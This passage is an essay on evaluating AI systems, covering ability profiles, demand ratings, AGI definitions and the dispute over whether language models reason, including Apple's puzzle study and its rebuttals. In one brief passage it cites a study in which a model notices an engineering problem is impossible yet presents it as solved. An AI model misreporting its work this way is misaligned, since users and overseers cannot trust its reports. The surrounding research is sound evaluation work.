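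## Task-oriented and ability-oriented evaluation

Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *Evaluation in artificial intelligence*, recommends task-oriented evaluation for specialised AI systems and ability-oriented evaluation for general ones. In the first, testers score a system on the tasks its developers designed it to solve, and in the second they characterise it by its cognitive abilities. A firm that wants a model only to add Roman numerals can test it on a sample of the sums it will have to do. This is harder for a firm that wants one assistant for contracts, spreadsheets and customer complaints, because nobody knows in advance what the staff will ask. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems for awareness, adds that information about abilities bears on how a system is likely to behave outside controlled conditions.

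### Averages and curves

An earlier lecture, Hernández-Orallo's *AI Evaluation* (2014), gives the usual task-oriented score as

$$\Phi(\pi, M, p) = \sum_{\mu \in M} p(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]$$

Here M is a set of tasks, p(μ) is the weight of task μ, and R(π, μ) is the result that system π gets on it. The formula uses the expected result because a system's results on the same task may vary between attempts. The score depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the system. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of sums without a carry and 50% of sums with one. It scores 82% if a fifth of the sums need a carry and 70% if half of them do.

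A useful ability score has to hold for mixes of tasks other than the one tested. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare a model to a high jumper. If we know she can clear two metres, we can predict that she will fail at three. Her success rate alone, say 85%, wouldn't let us predict much, because we wouldn't know how high the bar was.

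Models rarely have such a sharp limit, so a tester plots the success rate against item difficulty and finds the difficulty at which the model succeeds, say, half the time. Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *From Tasks to Tests*, quotes the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who in 1927 used "altitude" for the difficulty at which a test-taker reaches a given percentage of success. METR's 50% time horizon is an altitude, with difficulty measured by the time a person needs. Hernández-Orallo discusses other ways to measure abilities, such as adapting tests designed for people and animals or deriving problems of known difficulty from the theory of computation.

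### Two models that both score 70%

Suppose that a benchmark has equal numbers of items at five levels of difficulty, and that a model's success rate at level d is

$$f(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{s(d-a)}}$$

where a is the level at which it succeeds half the time and s is how steeply its success falls. One model, which I'll call Steep, has a = 4.0 and s = 2. Another, Flat, has a = 4.9 and s = 0.5.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Benchmark score |
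|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 100% | 98% | 88% | 50% | 12% | 70% |
| Flat | 88% | 81% | 72% | 61% | 49% | 70% |

Suppose a research laboratory has 10% of its work at level 3, 30% at level 4 and 60% at level 5. Steep would succeed on 31% of this work and Flat on 55%, so the laboratory should choose Flat. An office whose work is half level 1 and half level 2 should choose Steep, which would get 99% right against Flat's 84%. Neither buyer could tell this from the benchmark score. With the curves, each can calculate a model's expected success rate by weighting its success rate at each level by that level's share of their work, provided that their work at each level is about as hard for the model as the benchmark's items at that level.

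The altitude alone can mislead the office, because the ranking of Flat and Steep depends on how much reliability the buyer needs. At 50% success, Flat's altitude is 4.9 and Steep's is 4.0. At 95% success, Steep's altitude is about 2.5, while Flat has none, because it would succeed only 92% of the time even at level 0. The tester should therefore publish the whole curve.

### A separate choice from outcome and process

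Ability-oriented evaluation need not concern process, even though an ability sounds like something inside the test-taker. A success curve contains only results. The machine with a table of all 8,100 two-digit sums would succeed at every level of difficulty within that range, and the curve would not show that it was looking the answers up.

Hernández-Orallo also separates the choice between tasks and abilities from the choice between white-box and black-box evaluation. In white-box evaluation, the tester uses a system's program to work out how well it will perform, while in black-box evaluation the tester observes its behaviour. White-box evaluation can still be used for a construct defined by its outcomes, as when someone studies the code of a noughts-and-crosses program to prove that it never loses.

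Real tests exist for all four combinations, although some fit their places only roughly.

| | Outcome | Process |
|---|---|---|
| **Tasks** | GDPval and the Remote Labor Index | International Mathematical Olympiad |
| **Abilities** | Google DeepMind's ten faculties | Embretson's Spatial Learning Ability Test |

OpenAI's GDPval gives models assignments from dozens of occupations, and professionals compare the finished work with a human expert's. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, consists of freelance projects, and evaluators judge whether a client would accept the result. In both, evaluators assess the finished work, not the method. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system on whole pieces of work before deploying it, because such tests can inform that decision and help predict economic effects. They see tests of cognitive abilities as a complement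 that can help explain why a system fails.

At the Mathematical Olympiad, a correct answer without a valid argument earns few marks, though the written proof need not reflect how the contestant found it. The British driving test is a clearer example of scoring tasks partly by method, since examiners assess whether drivers check their mirrors.

Embretson's folding items get harder as they require more rotation and folding, so a high score means that a person can carry out long sequences of these operations, provided that she solves the items by mentally rotating and folding. If she uses another method, her score still measures how difficult an item she can solve, but it no longer measures folding.

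Burnell and colleagues propose to report, for each faculty, the percentage of people a system outperforms in a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Whether this is fully ability-oriented depends on how they calculate the scores. The simplest method they mention is to combine the results of all the tasks for a faculty, which could produce a task-oriented average labelled as an ability. They suggest that the kind of statistical model psychologists use for item difficulty could be more robust.

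### Rating what each item demands

One scale of difficulty isn't enough for a general-purpose model, because an item can be hard in different ways. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2026) rate items on 18 scales. Eleven are for general capabilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five are for areas of knowledge such as the natural sciences. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the item is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume, which reflects how long the item takes a competent person. They also record how hard the answer is to guess, as a nineteenth number.

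The last three are meant to separate an item's difficulty from the abilities it requires. If a tester puts ten easy additions into one item and marks it correct only when all ten answers are right, the item is much harder than a single addition but requires no more skill with numbers. Its volume rating should be higher, but its quantitative reasoning rating should stay the same.

The researchers wrote a rubric for each scale that describes levels 0 to 5 and gives three examples of each level. They had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. One of their illustrations is a well-known story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Saying where Sally will look for the marble requires keeping track of her false belief. They suggest that this question might be level 4 for modelling other minds but level 0 for quantitative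 reasoning.

To make the levels comparable across scales, Zhou and colleagues used a rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(l−1) can solve an item at level l, or one in a hundred at level 3 and one in ten thousand at level 5. They based the rule on how many people reach each stage of education and left proper calibration to future work.

Five of the researchers also rated samples of the items and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's ratings agreed with theirs at 0.86 on average, on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model to describe the tests that language models take may seem circular, but reply that the annotating model only applies rubrics, which contain human experts' judgements. This is a reasonable defence of the ratings as a summary of human opinion, but it doesn't establish that an item places the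 same demands on a model as on a person.

Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to check whether benchmarks measure what their developers claim. For the claimed abilities, a benchmark's levels had to have a high enough average and a wide enough spread. For all other abilities, the average had to be low. None of the 20 benchmarks met both requirements. For example, one set of civil service exam questions is supposed to test logical reasoning, but it met the first requirement only for knowledge of applied and social sciences. The researchers chose the cut-offs themselves, but the example shows how a score labelled "reasoning" could depend heavily on knowledge.

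### From ratings to an ability profile

To estimate a model's ability on one scale, the researchers group the items by their level on that scale and drop any item with a higher rating on another scale. Otherwise, an easy chemistry question that required very difficult logic could make the model look ignorant of chemistry. They calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit a curve that falls as the level rises. The model's ability is roughly the level where the curve crosses 50%. The 18 abilities together form the model's profile.

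For the language model Llama-3.1-405B and knowledge of the natural sciences, this procedure left 3,785 items. The model got 62% of them right, and its measured ability was 4.3. Zhou and colleagues point out that if each of the 699 level-5 items were repeated 500 times, the model's average score would fall below 40%. Its measured ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change.

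This protects the ability score against changes in the number of items at each level, but not against every change in the items. The procedure keeps items even when their other demands are as high as the one of interest. If new level-4 science questions also required level-4 logic and the old ones didn't, the model's success rate at level 4 would probably fall, and so would its estimated knowledge of science, even though it knew as much as before.

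An advantage of the method over factor analyses of leaderboards is that a model's profile depends only on its own results, so adding or removing other models doesn't change it. Zhou and colleagues note that two factor analyses of language models, done a few months apart, found different factors.

The figures for the strongest models are less reliable. These models still succeed fairly often at level 5, so the researchers have to extend the curve beyond their data to find where it crosses 50%. To do this, they assume no success at level 20 and give this assumption half of the total weight in the fit. The strongest of the 15 models they tested is OpenAI's o1, and stronger models would need harder items.

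The profiles help explain why one model can get very different scores on benchmarks with similar labels. A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 90.5% on the GSM8K word problems and 13.3% on the harder part of OlymMATH, a set of Olympiad problems. Its estimated ability in quantitative reasoning was 4.5. A typical GSM8K item is at level 2, while the hard Olympiad problems are mostly around level 4 and sometimes reach level 5. Whether this model can do mathematical reasoning therefore depends on the level of the problems.

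### Predicting success on new items

For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues also trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The forest uses the 19 numbers for an item to estimate the probability that the model will get the item right. Its discrimination is how often it gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen item that the model got right than to a randomly chosen item that the model got wrong. A perfect predictor would always do this, and guessing would do it half the time.

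On new items from familiar tasks, the forest ranked such pairs correctly 84% of the time, averaged over the models with more weight for the more accurate ones. The figure fell to 81% when the researchers tested it on whole tasks left out of its training, and to 75% on whole benchmarks left out. Its predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and about four on new benchmarks.

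A language model trained to predict success from the text of the items did as well as the ratings on familiar tasks, but fell to 79% on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks. A model's average score alone gives no way to rank the items. Predictions based on the ratings therefore transfer to unfamiliar material better than those from the other methods tested.

In the 2025 preprint of the article, Zhou and colleagues report that the figure for predictions on new benchmarks fell by 5 to 11 points for models that reason at length before answering and by 1 to 6 points for the others. They suggest that the battery has too few very hard items to reveal where the strongest models fail. The larger drop is more relevant because the current leading models are reasoning models.

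The forest learns from the items' ratings and doesn't use the model's ability profile, so its success is better evidence that the ratings describe the items well than that the 18 abilities describe the model well. Zhou and colleagues also call the profiles a source of causal explanation. They argue, for instance, that the DeepSeek model would do much worse on GSM8K if its quantitative ability fell to 1. This is plausible, but they infer it from the profiles and don't test it by altering the model.

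### Abilities with human names

A reader who learns that a model has a logical reasoning ability of 4.3 may conclude that it reasons as people do. The researchers' language sometimes encourages this. Burnell and colleagues say that their list of faculties concerns what a system accomplishes, but they choose the faculties by asking which "cognitive processes" let people cope with a complex world. They also propose to evaluate the processes involved in creativity. *Scales++* (2025), which uses the demand ratings to pick small subsets of benchmarks, describes a rating as how much an ability contributes to success on an item, which, taken literally, is a claim about what happens inside whoever solves the item.

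Zhou and colleagues have a good answer to part of this objection. They chose familiar names so that people could understand the scales, and they don't assume that people and models share a structure of abilities. They count two abilities as distinct if many conceivable tasks would require a high level of one but not of the other. In the preprint, they leave out some human abilities, such as working memory, because they don't consider them very insightful for AI. Prunty and colleagues do include working memory on their list, although Hernández-Orallo is a coauthor of both papers.

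But what a task requires depends on who is doing it. A pupil has to do arithmetic to add 47 and 38, while the machine with the table only has to look up the answer. A rater who says that an item demands logical reasoning is presumably thinking of how a person would solve it, and the levels are based on how many people could solve it. So the ratings describe difficulty for people, and only experiments can show whether they also predict difficulty for a model.

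For the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, they mostly do. They could still miss a weakness caused by an unfamiliar process. Some language models, for example, fail on sums with cascading carries. A human rater would probably put 346 + 257, where the carry cascades, at the same level as 346 + 238, which has a single carry. The tester would see some unexplained failures at that level, but she could not tell from the profile which sums to avoid.

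Prunty and colleagues warn that a model may pass a test written for people, such as one about other people's beliefs, by matching it to similar stories in its training data, and then fail on unfamiliar stories. Hernández-Orallo argues in the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* that testers can't use human tests directly to measure AI systems' abilities, though they can adapt some elements of them.

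A developer can avoid most of the confusion by explaining once that a score of 4.3 for logical reasoning means the model succeeds on about half of the items that raters put at that level for logical reasoning and no higher on any other scale. Raters use whole numbers, so 4.3 is a point on the fitted curve. The developer can then use "logical reasoning" as a convenient label for an outcome-defined ability.

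### Two definitions of artificial general intelligence

The same choices arise when researchers define artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can match people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. *Levels of AGI*, which Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2023, explicitly defines AGI by outcomes. One of its principles is to focus on capabilities, not processes, so a system could qualify without thinking as people do or being conscious. It grades systems by how well they perform compared with skilled adults and by the range of tasks they can do.

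*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), requires an AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests systems on ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists derived largely from correlations between people's test scores. Models' abilities may not divide up in the same way, and in Ilić and Gignac's leaderboard data they didn't seem to. The ten abilities can still be used as a checklist of things an educated adult can do.

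The 2025 definition is mainly about results, but it restricts how a model may achieve some of them, as a memory test does when it forbids notes. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues regard it as a workaround when a model makes up for missing long-term memory by keeping a very long history in its input. Under the principle in *Levels of AGI*, this would count as remembering if the results were equally good.

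The two also differ from the framework of Burnell and colleagues in how they treat a single serious weakness. A system with full marks on nine of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities and zero on long-term memory would score 90%. Burnell and colleagues look at each faculty separately, and say that a system below the human median on even one has a significant weakness and is likely to struggle in at least some real situations. Hernández-Orallo's lecture lists both the average and the worst case as ways of combining results. A firm that needs an assistant to remember its customers from one month to the next should look at the memory score, even if the average is high.

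## The dispute over whether language models reason

Both *A Definition of AGI* and the framework of Burnell and colleagues include reasoning among the abilities to test. But researchers disagree about whether language models reason, even when they look at the same results. They disagree partly because they have different views of what the models can do, and partly because they use the word "reasoning" for several constructs.

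### Four definitions

| Definition of reasoning | What would show that a model reasons | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Solving new problems that require inference | High scores on problems it can't have seen and can't guess | Scores that collapse once the familiar problems are gone |
| Applying rules independently of content | Equal success when names, numbers or symbols change and the rule doesn't | Success only with familiar content, although the unfamiliar version is no harder |
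| Producing intermediate steps that cause the answer | Answers that change as expected when a researcher changes a step | Answers that stay the same whatever happens to the steps |
| Occupying the place that reasoning has in a network of abilities | Scores that correlate with other abilities as the theory predicts | Correlations that still don't fit after researchers improve the tests |

The first definition concerns outcomes but excludes remembered answers. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) starts from a similar definition of reasoning as the ability to draw conclusions and make decisions from available knowledge.

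The survey describes formal reasoning as explicit manipulation of symbols according to rules, which is closer to the second definition. That definition concerns process, though testers usually check it by altering items and comparing scores. A strict version would exclude people, because the content of an argument affects whether they accept it. Many people accept "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" because the conclusion is true, but far fewer accept "All dogs need water, cats need water, so cats are dogs", which has the same invalid form. Anyone who uses this definition therefore has to say how much an item's content may affect the answer.

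For the third definition, the causal requirement is essential. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) represents a model's reasoning as

$$T, A = M(x, C)$$

where the model M receives a prompt x and context C, and produces intermediate steps T and an answer A. Nothing in the formula makes A depend on T. A model that settled on its answer first and then composed a justification would satisfy it.

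The tampering experiments on faithfulness test whether a model's answer depends on its written steps. Even without tampering, a model sometimes writes correct steps and then gives a wrong answer. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 made 31 errors on logic problems of depth seven, despite writing out its reasoning in full. The correct answer was "true" in all 31 cases. The model's accuracy rose again at depth eight, and it was about 96% on the standard problems of depth seven, so the errors are evidence of an occasional fault in getting from the steps to the answer.

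According to *Think Fast* (2026), the best models can reliably follow a chain of five or six links without writing any intermediate text. Under a definition of reasoning that requires written steps, they aren't reasoning in such cases. If internal steps count, a researcher has to look inside the model to find out whether it took any.

### Changed rules and changed numbers

In the 2023 paper *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested the second definition by giving models familiar tasks with one assumption changed, which they called counterfactual tasks. One was addition in base nine, where a column carries when it reaches nine. The pupil who adds 47 and 38 in columns gets 15 in the units column, which is one nine and six, so she writes 6, carries 1 and answers 86. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at two-digit addition in base ten and much worse in base nine, although the same method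 works for both. The researchers concluded that the models relied partly on procedures tied to the usual version of a task.

In 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested people and GPT models on letter puzzles such as "if abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become?" When the alphabet was shuffled, people stayed fairly accurate and the GPT models got worse. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that the models had trouble counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, and that GPT-4 did well once it could write and run code.

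GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published later that year, turned GSM8K word problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. Scores differed between sets of variants and tended to fall when the numbers changed. The researchers also added sentences that seemed relevant but weren't. In one problem, a man picks kiwis over three days, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Scores fell by up to 65% on such problems. This counts against the claim that the models apply rules regardless of content, although a pupil used to textbooks in which every number matters might also subtract the five.

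These results come from models that are now old. Content still seemed to affect the performance of at least one much stronger model, GPT-5.2, in Beger and colleagues' test with unfamiliar symbols. *GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 solved only 67% of grade-school mathematics problems when it had to search for information. This doesn't settle whether GPT-5 would pass GSM-Symbolic, because a model that fails to find a fact may still be able to reason from it when given it.

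### Apple's puzzles

Mirzadeh also co-wrote *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), the paper that made this dispute famous. It used four puzzles because they could be made harder without changing the rules, and a simulator checked every move.

| Puzzle | Task | How difficulty rises | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | At least 2ⁿ − 1 moves | 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
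| Checker Jumping | Make n red and n blue checkers swap sides by sliding and jumping | At least (n + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless her own is there | More pairs | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | More blocks | Varied; for DeepSeek-R1, 4 blocks with no randomness in its word choice and 30 with it |

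"The Illusion of Thinking" mainly tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models on puzzles, comparing versions that write a long chain of thought with versions that don't, over 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The versions without a chain of thought did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, the reasoning models did better on harder ones, and both scored close to zero on the hardest. Near the difficulty where their scores collapsed, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of their token allowance left.

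The researchers then put a solution algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt. Accuracy didn't improve, and it still collapsed at roughly the same puzzle size. They found this surprising because following a given procedure should take much less computation than discovering one. They concluded that the models don't develop a general ability to reason beyond a certain complexity.

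This is mainly a claim about the second definition, since someone who has a rule should be able to apply it to eight disks as well as to six. The experiments with supplied algorithms support it better than the ordinary scores do, because they remove the need to find a method. But a list of moves is still an outcome. The simulator checks whether each move is legal and whether the disks reach the target peg, but not whether the model applied the rule or found the moves another way. The researchers also examined Claude's chains of thought for candidate solutions, which gives some evidence about its search if the text reflects that search faithfully.

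### Output limits and impossible crossings

By 9 June 2025 the argument was already about test design. The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), soon followed, and it begins with the length of the answers. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model writes one at a time, so a full solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13. A model limited to 64,000 tokens therefore has room for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one.

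This can't explain the collapse at eight disks, where the whole solution takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the models fail well before the limit and suggests that they choose to stop, citing one that wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move usually comes early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. Giving up would explain an unfinished list of moves, but not a move that puts a large disk on a small one. The later version also omits puzzles with more than 12 disks.

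Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks onwards, often making legal moves back and forth without progress. The exact success rates are uncertain because there were only ten trials at each size, but the length of a single answer evidently did not fully explain the failures.

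Lawsen was right about River Crossing. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat has three seats, and Shojaee and colleagues had counted every attempt at those sizes as a failure. They removed those cases and replied that the models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs. That collapse seems to have been specific to the models they tested, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the solvable two-seat puzzles, which go up to three pairs.

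Gemini also solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with four seats. This takes many moves, but the method is simple because one pair can stay in the boat and take the others across a pair at a time. The model did worst with four or five pairs and three seats, where there are few safe ways across. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, which is another of Lawsen's objections. Shojaee and colleagues largely agree, and say they use size to follow a model's behaviour within one puzzle, not to compare puzzles.

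An impossible puzzle can be a good test item if the scoring gives credit for recognising that it is impossible. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) pairs consistent engineering problems with flawed versions, and reports that a model can notice the flaw yet still present the problem as solved. A tester who scores only the final report would miss that the model had noticed. The original River Crossing test would have failed even a model that noticed a puzzle was impossible and said so.

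Lawsen also points out that the Blocks World prompt requires the fewest possible moves, while the simulator accepts any valid solution. Finding the shortest solution is much harder, so a model that followed the instructions might attempt more than the scoring required. All these objections concern measurement, so a sceptic can accept them all, repair the tests and keep her definition of reasoning.

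### A wrong rule or an accumulation of slips

Even a small chance of error at each move can make a long solution likely to fail. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so if a model has the same chance of an error at every move, each extra disk roughly squares its chance of a perfect solution. A model that succeeds 90% of the time with five disks would succeed 81% of the time with six, 43% with eight and 3% with ten.

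Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that assuming independent slips fits real models poorly, and proposed a different account. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the parts of the text that matter for the next token. They suggest that small errors in attention add up over a long task until a wrong token wins. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which the model can go wrong. With two such directions, it reduces to

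$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

where a is the accuracy and c the length of the task. Suppose that r is 0.0001 and c is the number of moves. Accuracy is then 92% with six disks, 46% with seven, 14% with eight and 4% with nine. On a graph this looks like a collapse, but neither the noise rate nor the method changes.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the account on Tower of Hanoi. They labelled ten disks in random order so that a memorised solution wouldn't help, gave the models a simple algorithm for choosing each move, and asked for the first c moves. Accuracy fell as c rose, in good agreement with the formula. Since the models only had to follow the algorithm, Raju and Netrapalli conclude that they failed because small errors accumulated.

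Shojaee and colleagues found evidence against one version of this explanation when they removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words and its performance still collapsed. This does not rule out Raju and Netrapalli's account, because errors in attention would remain even if a model always chose its most probable word. Their account has more difficulty explaining where the errors occur. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. If errors depended only on how many moves the model had made, it should have gone wrong at about the same point in both puzzles. Something else apparently changes with the size of the puzzle, perhaps the model's method.

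Raju and Netrapalli found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition didn't follow the formula at all as the numbers got longer, but it did when they had the model add digit by digit with a prescribed algorithm. They suggest that the model uses different algorithms for numbers of different lengths. If so, the model might meet a process definition of addition for short numbers but not for long ones.

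How much this matters depends on whether a slip counts as a failure to reason. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, define reasoning as producing a sequence of valid steps from the start to the goal. By that definition, a model that makes one illegal move, whatever the cause, hasn't reasoned its way to a solution. Raju and Netrapalli seem to think of reasoning as working out what to do, so on their view a model could reason correctly and still slip when carrying out the steps. The two groups could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the model reasoned in a given run.

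Utsho and colleagues also offer a test to tell the cases apart. They expect a model that follows a real algorithm to get worse gradually, and one that relies on rough patterns to collapse abruptly. The test doesn't work for Tower of Hanoi, because a model that follows the right algorithm with a small error rate also gets worse very quickly as disks are added, as a formula in their paper implies.

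### Permission to write code

Lawsen asked several models to write a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he admits that he ran too few trials for a firm statistical result. He takes their success as evidence that they understand the solution and fail only at writing out every move.

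Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data. They compare the experiment to a mathematics exam in which students integrate by hand, even though software would give the answer, because the teacher wants to know what they understand.

This objection concerns the definition. Whether to allow code depends on what the score is meant to measure, just as it does with calculators in an arithmetic test. If code is banned, the test only measures how well models carry out a method unaided. Neither version is a very good test of whether models can find a method, because the program that solves the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise. A new puzzle with no published solution would be better, and models could be allowed to write code for it.

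Other researchers used software to keep track of the steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits the 20-disk puzzle into single moves. Several model calls vote on each move until one option is far enough ahead, and the system discards answers that show signs of being unreliable. It completed over a million moves without an error. A model working alone would need an error rate below about one in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of doing the same. The models therefore chose single moves well enough for voting to remove the mistakes, but the researchers had divided the puzzle into steps for them.

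Outside checks help some models more than others. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), models either answered a logic puzzle directly or made moves, checked the board for violations and corrected their mistakes. Checking raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking from 28.6% to 33.3% on the same 84 puzzles. The largest gain was 30 points, for a model without extended thinking. An outside check can thus make up for some of what a model doesn't do by itself.

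### How later models do

The points of collapse have moved since June 2025, by different amounts for different models. Utsho and colleagues tested models on nine kinds of puzzle at rising levels of difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro failed there, but it solved every level up to the sixth in a test of logical formulas, where most of the others failed from the third level on. No model got past the fourth level of a puzzle about pouring water between jugs. These uneven results are evidence against a single threshold of complexity beyond which models stop reasoning. Sceptics can also fairly cite them, because they show that success on one kind of puzzle doesn't reliably carry over to another.

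Results on the first definition have changed faster. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes 100 questions from a workshop. At the first stage, 41 of them remained unsolved after every model had made 20 attempts at each. Four months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra answered 91 of the 100 correctly in a single attempt. GPT-6 Sol answered 86 and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 85. If the answers didn't leak in the meantime, this is strong evidence that models can solve unfamiliar problems.

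A model can also solve a problem once and fail it the next time. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, GPT-6 Sol attempted 25 of the engineering problems three times each. It solved 24 at least once, but only 16 all three times. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 every time. Someone who thinks reasoning means having a rule will take Sol's failures more seriously than someone who asks only whether the model can find the answer.

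### Reasoning in a network of abilities

Freiesleben proposes defining reasoning by its place in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which arranges human abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning and working memory, and a general factor at the top accounts for the correlations among these broad abilities.

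A developer who followed his proposal would first build a benchmark for each narrow task. She would check that its items represent the task, that it agrees with other benchmarks of the same task and that it predicts the outcomes people want to use it to predict. The reasoning score would be a weighted average of these benchmarks. She would then compare scores across many models. Reasoning should correlate with working memory, as it does in people, and hardly at all with emotional intelligence. She could say that the benchmark measures reasoning only if the correlations fit, and then only relative to this network of expected correlations.

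Freiesleben says some studies suggest that a model can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which the human theory doesn't lead us to expect. Either benchmark might be at fault, for example because the model had seen the answers to the reasoning questions, or the theory might not fit language models. Freiesleben says that no simple rule decides among these explanations, but he would usually doubt the benchmarks first, because machine-learning researchers have little experience validating them. Revising the theory is a bigger step, since on his account it changes what "reasoning" means.

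A correlation, however, describes a set of models, so one model's profile can't contradict it by itself. Suppose three models outperform 90%, 95% and 99% of people on reasoning, and 5%, 10% and 20% on working memory. The two scores rise together, as the theory predicts, even though hardly any person has a profile like any of these. A developer who checked only the correlation would find nothing wrong. To count such a profile as evidence against reasoning, she would have to add a requirement about the level of working memory.

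People need working memory to reason partly because they have to keep the premises in mind. A model has the premises in its prompt and can write down intermediate results, so its reasoning may depend less on whatever a memory test measures. Freiesleben accepts that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in models than in people. He still prefers to start from the human theory, because people who hear that a model reasons well will expect it to have the abilities that accompany reasoning in humans. A lawyer might assume, for instance, that such a model can also keep track of a complicated case.

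If a developer blames the benchmarks for every mismatch and makes a new test instead of changing her verdict, no result could show that a model doesn't reason. She can avoid this by saying beforehand which correlations she expects and how many well-made tests would have to disagree before she gave up the claim.

### If everyone accepted the same data

If both sides accepted all of the results above, they would have little left to dispute under the first definition except whether the questions were new enough. Under the second, they would still have to decide how much a system's performance may change with different symbols or a longer puzzle if the system is to count as having the rule. Most of the scores in this dispute don't bear on the third and fourth definitions, which require experiments on the steps and correlations across many independent models.

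Test scores wouldn't settle all of the disagreement. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that the standard definitions of reasoning don't fit the computations performed by transformers, the networks behind current language models. If that is right, the models don't reason under those definitions, however high they score. A critic could accept the mismatch but conclude that the definitions need revising because they were written with people in mind.

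The sceptic's best argument relies on tests that supply the algorithm. A person who understands the rule for solving the Tower of Hanoi and can follow it for six disks can follow it for eight, given time and a board. If a model is given the rule and still makes illegal moves, it lacks some of what we mean by being able to follow a rule. More training might move the failures to larger puzzles without removing them. High scores on new questions don't refute this argument, because nobody outside the company that trained the model can check how closely those questions resemble the training data.

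Defenders can answer that reasoners make slips, and that a mathematician who miscopies one line of a long calculation can still reason. Shojaee and colleagues didn't report how well people write out 255 moves without a board. A system that writes a correct program and answers most of a set of questions that earlier systems couldn't answer does much of what people value reasoning for. On this view, the sceptic has to name something that reasoning makes possible and the model can't do.

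Defenders also complain that each time a model passes a test, sceptics think of another. The complaint is fair when a sceptic changes her definition of reasoning, for example by saying that solving unpublished problems would show reasoning and then, once a model has solved them, asking for human-like working memory. But sceptics can also introduce a new test without changing their definition. Shojaee and colleagues turned from mathematics benchmarks to puzzles partly because models might have trained on the benchmark problems, and remembering answers had never counted as reasoning.

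Defenders of the claim that language models reason also change tests. Lawsen asked models to write a program after they had failed to list the moves, and writing a program tests a different ability. Either side may replace a bad test, but it should say whether it is replacing the test or the construct.

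## Whether predicting performance on new kinds of input requires knowing the process

Sceptics about reasoning in language models often have a practical reason for asking how a model gets its answers. They expect a model that relies on shortcuts to fail under distribution shift, when its inputs differ in kind from those in its training or tests. If they are right, even a buyer who cares only about results has to study the process before using a model on new kinds of input.

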